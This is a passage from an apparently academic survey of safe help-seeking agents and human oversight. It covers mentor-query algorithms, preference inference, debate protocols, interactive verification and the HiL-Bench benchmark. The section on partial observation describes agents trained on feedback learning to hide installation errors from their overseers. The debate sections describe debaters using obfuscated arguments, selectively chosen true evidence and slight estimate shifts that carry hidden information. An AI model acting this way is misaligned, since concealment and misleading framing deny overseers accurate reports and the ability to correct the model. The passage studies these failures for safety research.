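Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, do not assume a finite list of states. Their agent considers the world-models that together make up, say, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious plan. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero.

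They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, one possible model matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts no reward ever again. No observation made before the event can count against this model, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps taking it seriously and avoids the event. Designers don't have to describe the event to the agent in advance, which is valuable if they can't list everything that might go wrong. But the agent is a mathematical ideal that could be run only with very simple models, and the performance guarantee doesn't specify how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

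The agent that Cohen and colleagues study only tries to imitate a demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As it learns, the models agree more often and it asks less. Anything that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

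In a toy example, the demonstrator chooses the features of restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models and, over 20 runs, asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client quit. Only about three steps in eight involved a client's request, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of these requests. The proof limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities. If all the models started with equal weight, the limit in this example would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too high to be informative because the sum can't exceed 32,768 even if the agent asks at every step. An agent may therefore ask for help rarely even when the proven limit is weak, at least when the demonstrator is one of the models on the list.

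### Measuring the chance of catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on weighing up models of the whole world, which is rarely practical. They use "catastrophe" to mean any harm that can't be repaired, including a car crash or a serious medical error as well as larger disasters.

At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's record, and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs for all the steps gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

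regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (agent's chance of avoiding it throughout).

Small risks matter much more when performance is measured by a product than by an average. An agent that runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step loses almost nothing per step compared with a perfectly safe mentor. Over 10,000 steps, though, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 percent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows, whereas standard theory requires this only of the average regret.

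The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality one sees whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. All it can learn from is what the mentor does. To use those answers elsewhere, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe for input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action, then

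|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did for x′. The constant L measures how quickly the old advice becomes less safe as the new input gets further from x′. If L is 0.5 and the two inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the old answer reduces safety by at most 0.01.

### Why no guarantee covers every case

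Asking for help less and less often is not safe in general, even with a perfectly safe mentor and local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's number of queries grows more slowly than its number of steps, its regret approaches 1 on some problems, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and becomes more dangerous towards the middle, as fast as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the right answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next, so it has to ask in every section or guess.

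Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the agent will choose wrongly in about half of the steps that fall there, or about 450,000. Each wrong choice carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over all of them.

The proof uses enough sections that the agent runs out of queries, but few enough that its mistakes can do harm. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask in each one. With a million, the wrong action would have so little room to become dangerous that an agent with L equal to 1 would avoid catastrophe at least 60 percent of the time, even if it was wrong at every step. A suitable number in between always exists if queries grow more slowly than steps. The result holds even if the agent knows L and every input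 in advance.

Dasgupta's circle is difficult for much the same reason. In both problems, the learner can infer little about other places from an answer about one. The remedy is also similar, since the mentor's behaviour has to follow some pattern that connects one situation to the next.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

In the proof, the pattern is a restriction on the mentor's policy, the rule that links each input to the mentor's action. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have limited complexity. One common measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each input. The refund rules have a VC dimension of 1 because a single request could be approved or refused, but no cut-off approves a large refund while refusing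 a smaller one. In the many-sections problem, either action is possible in each section regardless of the others, so the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated, meaning that no region receives more than a fixed multiple of what it would get if the inputs were spread evenly. If an adversary can choose the inputs, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Cut-offs on a continuous scale don't meet this stricter condition, because an adversary can keep choosing values in the range where the cut-off could still lie.

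Within these limits, the following algorithm works. It builds on Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy.

1. At each step, with a fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor whether or not the input looks unusual. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. If it did not ask, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
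3. The agent searches its record for the most similar input on which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that input is within a set distance, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and adds it to the record.

Hedge by itself would make few mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. An agent that only checked for familiar inputs would keep each mistake small but might make one at every step. Together, the two parts limit both the number of mistakes and the cost of each, and the regret is at most

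L × (distance allowed) × (number of mistakes).

The agent sets the allowed distance and the frequency of random questions according to how many steps it expects to take. For a longer run, it requires closer matches before acting alone. As runs get longer, the number of mistakes grows slowly but the loss from each one shrinks faster, so total regret falls towards zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks. With more than two possible actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and the bounds on queries and mistakes grow in proportion to the number of actions.

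Li, Littman and Walsh's learner had to avoid all errors and could need a separate answer for almost every rule on its list. Plaut and colleagues' agent can make errors as long as it has good reason to think they are nearly harmless. In effect, Plaut and colleagues show that an agent that could learn the mentor's policy in a world without catastrophes can also learn it in a world with them, provided it can ask for help and old answers apply to similar cases.

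### What the rates mean for a million steps

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions (separate quantities needed to describe an input) grows. An agent needs around ten examples to have one within about 0.1 of every point on a line from 0 to 1, but around ten billion to do the same in ten dimensions.

The main terms in the bounds of Plaut and colleagues are T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) for queries and T^(−1/(2n+1)) for regret, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. The table gives their values for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

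| Dimensions | Queries | Mistakes | Distance allowed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

In one dimension, if the agent makes a million important decisions, it asks for help with about a tenth of them, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is within one percentage point of the mentor's. At a minute per answer, the mentor would spend about 1,670 hours, or roughly a working year, which might be acceptable for that many decisions. In ten dimensions, the agent would ask about 72 percent of its decisions, and answering would take the mentor about seven working years. Even with a perfectly safe mentor, the agent would be guaranteed only a 48 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

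In ten dimensions, the agent would need about 10⁴² steps to match the one-dimensional figures of a 10 percent query rate and a regret of 0.01, so waiting longer is not a realistic solution. The omitted factors also weaken the results. A single factor of log T, about 14 for a million steps, would raise the one-dimensional regret to 0.14 and the ten-dimensional regret to about 7. Regret here is a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1, so a limit of 7 provides no information.

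These are upper limits for the worst problem that fits the assumptions, and an actual agent might need far less help, as the restaurant example suggests. The limits are therefore a poor estimate of how much of a mentor's time an agent will need, but they are useful for showing what reduces the need for help. Narrow tasks with few relevant quantities need far fewer queries than open-ended ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

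### When actions have lasting consequences

The model so far rewards the agent only for avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, even though the mentor might have steered towards better ones. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues removes both restrictions. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent collects rewards as it acts, some mistakes are permanent, and nobody resets it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the gap between their totals grows at every later step.

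The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a harder problem into an easier one.

1. **From occasional answers to constant feedback.** Take any standard algorithm that learns by hearing the right answer after every step. Let it hear the answer only on a random selection of steps and ignore the rest. If it hears k answers in T steps, its expected mistakes are at most T/k times what it would make in k steps with full feedback.
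2. **From avoiding catastrophe to making few mistakes.** Follow that algorithm in familiar states and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As before, the total damage is at most L times the allowed distance times the number of mistakes.
3. **From earning high reward to avoiding catastrophe.** Use the same algorithm without any change. Its regret in the new setting is at most T + 1 times its total damage in the old one.

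The last step may seem surprising, because an agent can avoid disaster and still achieve nothing. It works because the agent never observes its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them and the guarantee holds at once for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular groups of states. Low total damage then means that the agent ends up in much the same states as the mentor, with much the same opportunities. The agent can still lose reward by acting differently from the mentor in those states, but local generalization limits that loss too.

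The bounds for both regret and queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million steps (T) in one dimension (n = 1), this gives about 32,000 queries and a regret of about 32,000 out of a maximum reward of a million. In ten dimensions, both figures are about 530,000. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, no one had previously proved that regret could be sublinear in this setting with infinitely many states. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

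For the original problem in one dimension, the new algorithm needs about 32,000 queries instead of the earlier algorithm's 100,000, but its bound on total damage is 0.03 instead of 0.01.

### Testing the assumptions against real mentors and tasks

These proofs compare the agent with its mentor, so the mentor has to be extraordinarily safe. A mentor who runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a million steps without one. An agent with a regret of 0.01 could then meet the proof's guarantee and still fail nearly two times in three. Nobody could confirm an error rate that low without watching the mentor make many millions of decisions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

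The mentor's policy also has to stay fixed. If the manager approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical one on Friday because they are tired, no single policy accounts for both answers. Cohen and colleagues allow more variation, including a demonstrator who acts partly at random or whose habits change over time, but only if the agent's list of models includes one that behaves exactly that way. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) instead has the agent learn to correct the expert's answers. Its regret bound has separate terms for estimating the risk of acting alone, estimating the risk after a query and learning how to respond to what the expert says.

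Knowing the policy class is a strong requirement too. No one can write down a set of policies that is certain to include the way an experienced doctor makes decisions. A wider set is more likely to include the doctor's policy, but it is also more complex, which increases the number of queries and mistakes. If the set includes every policy, the impossibility result applies again. The 2024 algorithm also has a computational problem, because it replaces an infinite class with a finite list of representative policies and updates their weights one by one. With a VC dimension of 10 and the one-dimensional settings in the table, that list could contain as many as 10⁵⁶ policies.

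The assumption about similarity may be the hardest to check. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. They probably carry similar risks, but if the danger rises sharply just above 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to place them far apart. Written instructions cause the same problem. "Delete the test database" and "delete the live database" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording would rate them as similar, and the agent would apply advice about the first to the second without asking.

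The agent doesn't need to know L or understand why two situations are similar, but it must compute the distance to its nearest past example without error. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and Plaut and colleagues describe building one as a major open problem. The proofs can't drop the local generalization assumption either, because without it avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the policy class is simple and the inputs are well spread out.

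The two algorithms of Plaut and colleagues learn only from the mentor's actions, so they cannot discover that the mentor is wrong. An agent that follows a mediocre mentor will be mediocre but have no regret, because regret is measured against the mentor. The agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter can do better than their mentors because they also observe rewards. If a mentor chooses at random between two actions and one gives twice the reward, Cohen and Hutter's agent learns to favour that one. Both agents need workable models of the environment to do this, which makes them less practical than the later algorithms of Plaut and colleagues.

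The mentor must also be available to answer. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain without penalty. It starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs but could do unlimited harm on others. Abstaining teaches it nothing, so it must sometimes act to learn. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent can't safely find out whether acting is worthwhile. Between these extremes, an agent that explores only near familiar inputs can succeed if the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed source. Abstaining must also be safe, as it may be for an agent that issues refunds but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

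## Proofs about what human guidance cannot settle

The guarantees in the last section compare an agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor's answers. Proofs about the answers themselves show that an agent can predict every choice a person makes and still not know what the person wants, and that a person who sees only part of the agent's work can end up rewarding it for hiding the rest.

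### What choices reveal about aims

Suppose the shop's manager approves refunds in the morning and refuses identical requests late in the afternoon. An agent could copy this pattern, but to do better it has to work out what the manager is trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits such behaviour into two parts. The reward function R gives the value the manager places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the manager's mistakes and biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer R from it.

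Very different pairs of R and p fit what the manager does.

| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|
| To treat identical requests alike | Well in the morning, badly when tired |
| Approvals in the morning and refusals in the afternoon | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit |
| Refusals in the morning and approvals in the afternoon | As badly as possible |

Every row predicts the same decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because whatever the person wants, some planner would produce that policy. Watching the manager for longer does not help, since the proof already assumes that the agent knows the policy perfectly. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible.

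Armstrong and Mindermann argue in four steps that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both R and p.

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes one short instruction and gives the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few short instructions are enough to build each of the last three rows of the table from the policy, so those rows are about as simple as any explanation can be.
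3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. A sensible account of the manager is therefore about as simple as one with exactly the opposite goal.
4. A sensible account is probably longer than the last three rows, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences.

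The fourth step is argued rather than proved, and the others assume a programming language whose basic operations are short. But if the fourth step is right, a preference for simplicity is harmful. In the usual version of the rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability, so an account that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. No observation can change that ratio, because both accounts fit everything the manager does.

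The best reply is that an agent can start with a modest assumption about how people err. If it assumes that people's decisions reflect their aims better when they are rested, the first row becomes the natural reading. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions would be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data.

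The wrong assumption can mislead the agent, however. Researchers often assume that people usually choose what is best for them and that their errors are random. An agent that assumed this would conclude that the manager likes refusing refunds in the afternoon. Asking the manager helps only if the agent also assumes something about how well people describe their own aims, because an answer is also behaviour that the agent has to interpret. What people say about their values can change, for example, with the order of the questions.

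### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the work

Standard training on human feedback assumes that people see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of it. In one example, an agent installing software can keep error messages out of the log that the person reads.

Suppose the installation works 60 percent of the time. Success is worth 10, and a failure with a visible error is worth −10. A hidden failure is worth −15, because nobody knows to repair it, and doing nothing is worth 0. Success always produces a message, so a blank log means the agent either did nothing or hid a failure. The person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it hid one, so they value a blank log at 0.2 × (−15) = −3.

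| What the agent does | Real average value | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 4.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −3 |

Hiding errors has a true value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0, but to the person giving feedback it looks worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−3) = 4.8. Training on their feedback therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. The person does allow for concealment, but they would have to suspect a hidden failure behind two-thirds of all blank logs for showing errors to look as good as hiding them.

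Lang and colleagues prove that something of this kind has to happen whenever training on partial observations leads the agent away from the best policy. The proof requires that each outcome always looks the same to the person. It compares how good a policy looks with how good it is:

apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, the left side must be larger for that policy. Either the person now overestimates the agent more, or they underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation, and they call the second overjustification when the agent sacrifices real value to achieve it. Neither problem requires any intention to deceive. Overjustification can occur when a successful installation normally leaves no message and a suspicious person assumes that the agent skipped it.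 The agent then learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read.

Developers can respond by building the person's limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person in four cases where the standard method had failed. The agent found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Developers using this approach must know what the person believes after seeing each log, but small errors about those beliefs do little harm if the feedback contains enough information to identify the person's goals.

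Sometimes an agent cannot learn a person's preferences from their feedback. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no amount of feedback can teach the agent how much the person minds this.

Lang and colleagues also suggest combining partial checks with full ones that take more effort. In the example above, suppose someone inspects the machine after a random 60 percent of blank logs and scores what they find. Hiding errors then appears to be worth about 1.9, slightly less than showing them. If the developers give a score of −100 each time they catch the agent hiding an error, inspecting about 7 percent of blank logs is enough. This works only if the inspections reliably find the failure and the agent cannot predict them.

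### Judging a computation too long to repeat

An agent's work may be too long for a person to check, even if the person can see all of it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They support the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

The proofs model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can handle the problems in NP. A debate with many rounds extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long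 it takes. A program with only 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10³⁰ different states, far too many for anyone to follow.

A dispute over a calculation of about a million steps shows how a judge can manage this.

1. One debater, the proposer, states what the computer's memory contains at the end.
2. The proposer also states what the memory contained halfway through.
3. The challenger picks the half that it thinks contains an error.
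4. They divide that half in the same way and continue. After 20 rounds, a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

If the final result is wrong, at least one half must contain an error whatever midpoint the proposer states, so a perfect challenger can trace the error to a single step. If the result is right, an honest proposer states the true midpoint each time, and the challenger has no error to find. In both cases, the judge reaches the right verdict by checking one step in a million.

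The theorem holds for optimal play, which may require an honest debater to carry out the whole calculation to know the true midpoint. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the question. They designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

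*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified and named in 2020. A debater defending a wrong answer can make an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short rebuttal. In the halving game, the challenger might be certain that the final result is wrong without knowing which half to attack. The theorem also requires a judge who never misjudges the last step, and experiments must test whether people come close to that.

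### Learning what convinces the judge

The original theorem assumes that the debaters know what will persuade the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn this. The debaters start with a set of possible judging standards, one of which is the judge's own. In each round, one debater predicts which of two labels is correct for a new case, both debaters present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true label and learn only whether that exchange convinced the judge.

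Competition can make this harder. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which competing debaters cannot learn the correct labels, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments in order to learn the judge's standard from the verdict, whereas a debater trying to win has less reason to test an argument that may fail.

Wrong verdicts also do more harm than in ordinary learning. For any fixed number d above 1, some problems can be learned with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts on such a problem, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. Suppose d is 10 and the judge gets 100 of 10,000 debates wrong. Ignoring constants, the debaters mislabel about 1,000 cases, or 10 percent. A comparable learner shown labels directly, 100 of them wrong, would make about 140 mistakes.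 On especially difficult problems like these, a judge who is 99 percent reliable may produce a much less reliable learner.

### True evidence, selected for effect

Even when a verdict is correct, the debaters may be able to choose among several true arguments for it. A debater defending the shop's refund software could illustrate every point with one supplier's faulty goods. The manager would correctly conclude that the software works, but might also form an unfairly low opinion of the supplier.

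In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this freedom in a debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater estimates the probability of each step of a computation, and the other can challenge any estimate. The judge samples a challenged step many times and rejects the estimate only if it differs from the result by more than a set tolerance. The first debater can therefore shift its estimates slightly up or down without losing.

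Those shifts can carry information about something unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal. Misleading framing motivates the proof, but the result measures how much the debate reveals about a hidden fact, not how far it distorts the judge's beliefs.

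The proposed defence is to check for shifts that persist across several rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits this particular strategy, but a debater could still choose which true things to mention.

### Checking a claim piece by piece

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption that the checker makes no mistakes. In its model, a person questions a single AI system about a fixed claim and accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks. A false claim can pass a check because the check happens to miss the fault or because the person carries out the check incorrectly.

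Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. The check is certain to expose a false claim only if it would reveal the fault and the person makes no slip, so the chance of passing is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes. Suppose each check catches half of all false claims when done properly, the person does it properly 95 percent of the time, and the AI system always supplies what the person needs. The bound for one round is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and over several rounds the bounds multiply.

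| Checks | False claim passes them all (at most) | True claim passes them all (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% |

More checks catch more false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim. If the shop wants to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 80 percent of true ones, the model cannot guarantee both, however many checks are used. A person who is right 98 percent of the time could meet both targets with five checks, accepting at most 3.5 percent of false claims and at least 90.4 percent of true ones.

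This approach suits some problems well, such as checking whether two matrices A and B multiply to give C. The checker can pick a random list t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with 20-by-20 matrices, five such checks meet the targets of accepting a wrong C at most 5 percent of the time and a correct C at least 90 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions about human effort, multiplying the matrices directly misses the first target, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in one long calculation.

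Rare faults are much harder to catch. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A random check lands on the broken one 1 percent of the time, so if the checker is right 90 percent of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the chance of false acceptance down to 5 percent. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes all of them is practically zero. Checking each requirement once would be far better.

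The model does not require the rounds to be independent, but its limits on error must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the AI system presents its answers in the most confusing way it can. Volunteers' average success rate would not establish that. Zhang and colleagues assumed their figures for human reliability rather than measuring them. They also had one language model check another through a looser form of questioning, without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On a set of very difficult questions, Haiku 4.5 accepted 32 percent of wrong first answers and only 25 percent of right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was correct.

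### Why no method can verify every system

Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can verify whether AI systems are safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies mainly on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

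Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever refund every order in the shop. Take an arbitrary program M, and write a new program that runs M without letting it touch any orders, then refunds every order if M finishes. The checker could then determine whether M ever finishes by checking the new program. Doing this for every M would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, so the checker cannot exist.

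This argument applies equally to a person following a fixed method, a machine and an AI supervisor, so replacing the expert with a more capable one would not help. Gumbau Mezquita adds that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so an AI system might be safe even if its safety cannot be proved in that formal system.

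But the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. People can easily see that a three-line program that never refunds more than $50 is safe in that respect. A checker can also answer "not proven" in hard cases, and a company can decline to use any system that gets that answer. This rejects some safe systems but lets no unsafe ones through. Developers can also design systems to be easy to check.

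Real computers are also finite. Gumbau Mezquita describes a proposal by Melo and colleagues to build only finite systems that are certain to halt, which a checker could in principle test exhaustively. Such testing may be infeasible in practice, since 300 bits of memory already allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that the test covers only one system at one moment, while a system that rewrites itself might become any finite system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can certify every safety statement that is true of all finite systems.

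Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. That is too strong if the certificate covers one limited property. The shop could send every refund through a small fixed program that blocks any over $50. As long as the agent cannot alter or bypass that program, no change to the agent can produce a refund above that limit. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such shields sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, but for many jobs the loss is small.

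### When more autonomy does not harm the person

A person who cannot fully verify an agent may still be able to rely on its incentives. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent that gains by asking less does not harm the person it works for. At each step, a fixed AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee.

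| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The person can replace the action or shut the system down |

The guarantee has two conditions.

- **The game has a shared potential.** There is a single function, Φ, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own expected total reward whenever that player alone changes strategy.
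- **Being asked has no separate benefit for the person.** The person's total reward equals Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's strategy. That remainder must not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by switching from asking to acting in one situation. Then Φ also rises by 3, and the person's total rises by 3 plus the change in the remainder. The second condition ensures that the remainder does not fall, so the person cannot lose. Without that condition, if the manager had been learning about the business from the agent's questions, the remainder might fall by 5 and leave the manager 2 worse off.

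The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, questions and oversight. The guarantee then follows almost by definition, and the hard part becomes writing a reward that reflects what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that developers cannot infer such a reward from the person's behaviour alone.

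The conditions can also hold approximately. Overman and Bayati show that if the agent's and the person's total rewards never differ by more than δ, any switch that raises the agent's total reward by more than 2δ also benefits the person. If their rewards differ only by private amounts of at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the person's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. Small differences in aims can therefore add up over a long task. With κ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 4, which is 400 times the largest private amount in a single step.

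In a version without shared rewards, the person can correct the agent only by shutting it down. The second condition then holds if being asked reduces the person's utility but not the agent's, and the person values the outcome of each proposed action at least as much as the agent does. The last requirement fails if the agent values the outcome of a risky action more than the person does.

Overman and Bayati tested the shared-reward version on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, using two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and the other in place of a human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones, but the training rewarded both models for this kind of coordination. The person in this game cannot stop an agent that chooses to act, so an agent that has not learned when to ask gets no correction.

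## Tests with simulated experts: do agents ask when they should?

The decision rules and the proofs assume that an agent can recognise when it needs help. Researchers test this by giving an agent work it cannot finish alone and access to a simulated expert who has the missing information. HiL-Bench, the set of programming and database tasks by Trinh and colleagues, is one of the most thorough of these tests.

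### Tasks that require a question

Trinh and colleagues started from two older benchmarks with complete instructions, one for software engineering and one for writing database queries in SQL. Annotators took 150 tasks from each benchmark and built three to five blockers into each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42 percent are missing facts, 36 percent are ambiguous requests and 22 percent are contradictions.

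Every blocker has a single exact answer, which the agent can neither look up nor reasonably guess. Annotators could not, for example, leave out the number of retries if most programmers would set it to three. A task was also kept only if the models used for checking solved it at most 5 percent of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one solved it nearly 90 percent of the time when given every answer. A low score on HiL-Bench therefore mostly reflects poor asking rather than poor programming.

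Most blockers surface only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs. For example, a request to list "overcrowded" schools looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds nothing that records or defines overcrowding. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the written request for each SQL task and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database. It resolved 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 61 percent when it could explore the database.

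The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, and Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, answers them. The model's parameters stay frozen so that every agent faces the same respondent. It resolves at most one blocker per question. It recognised 91 percent of the questions that human annotators judged relevant and turned away the rest.

### Scoring the questions

Ask-F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of blockers that it resolved:

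Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5 percent. A simple average of the two would be 44 percent, which would reward the agent for asking so many questions. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80 percent. An agent that resolved one blocker with a single question and guessed at the other four would score 33 percent.

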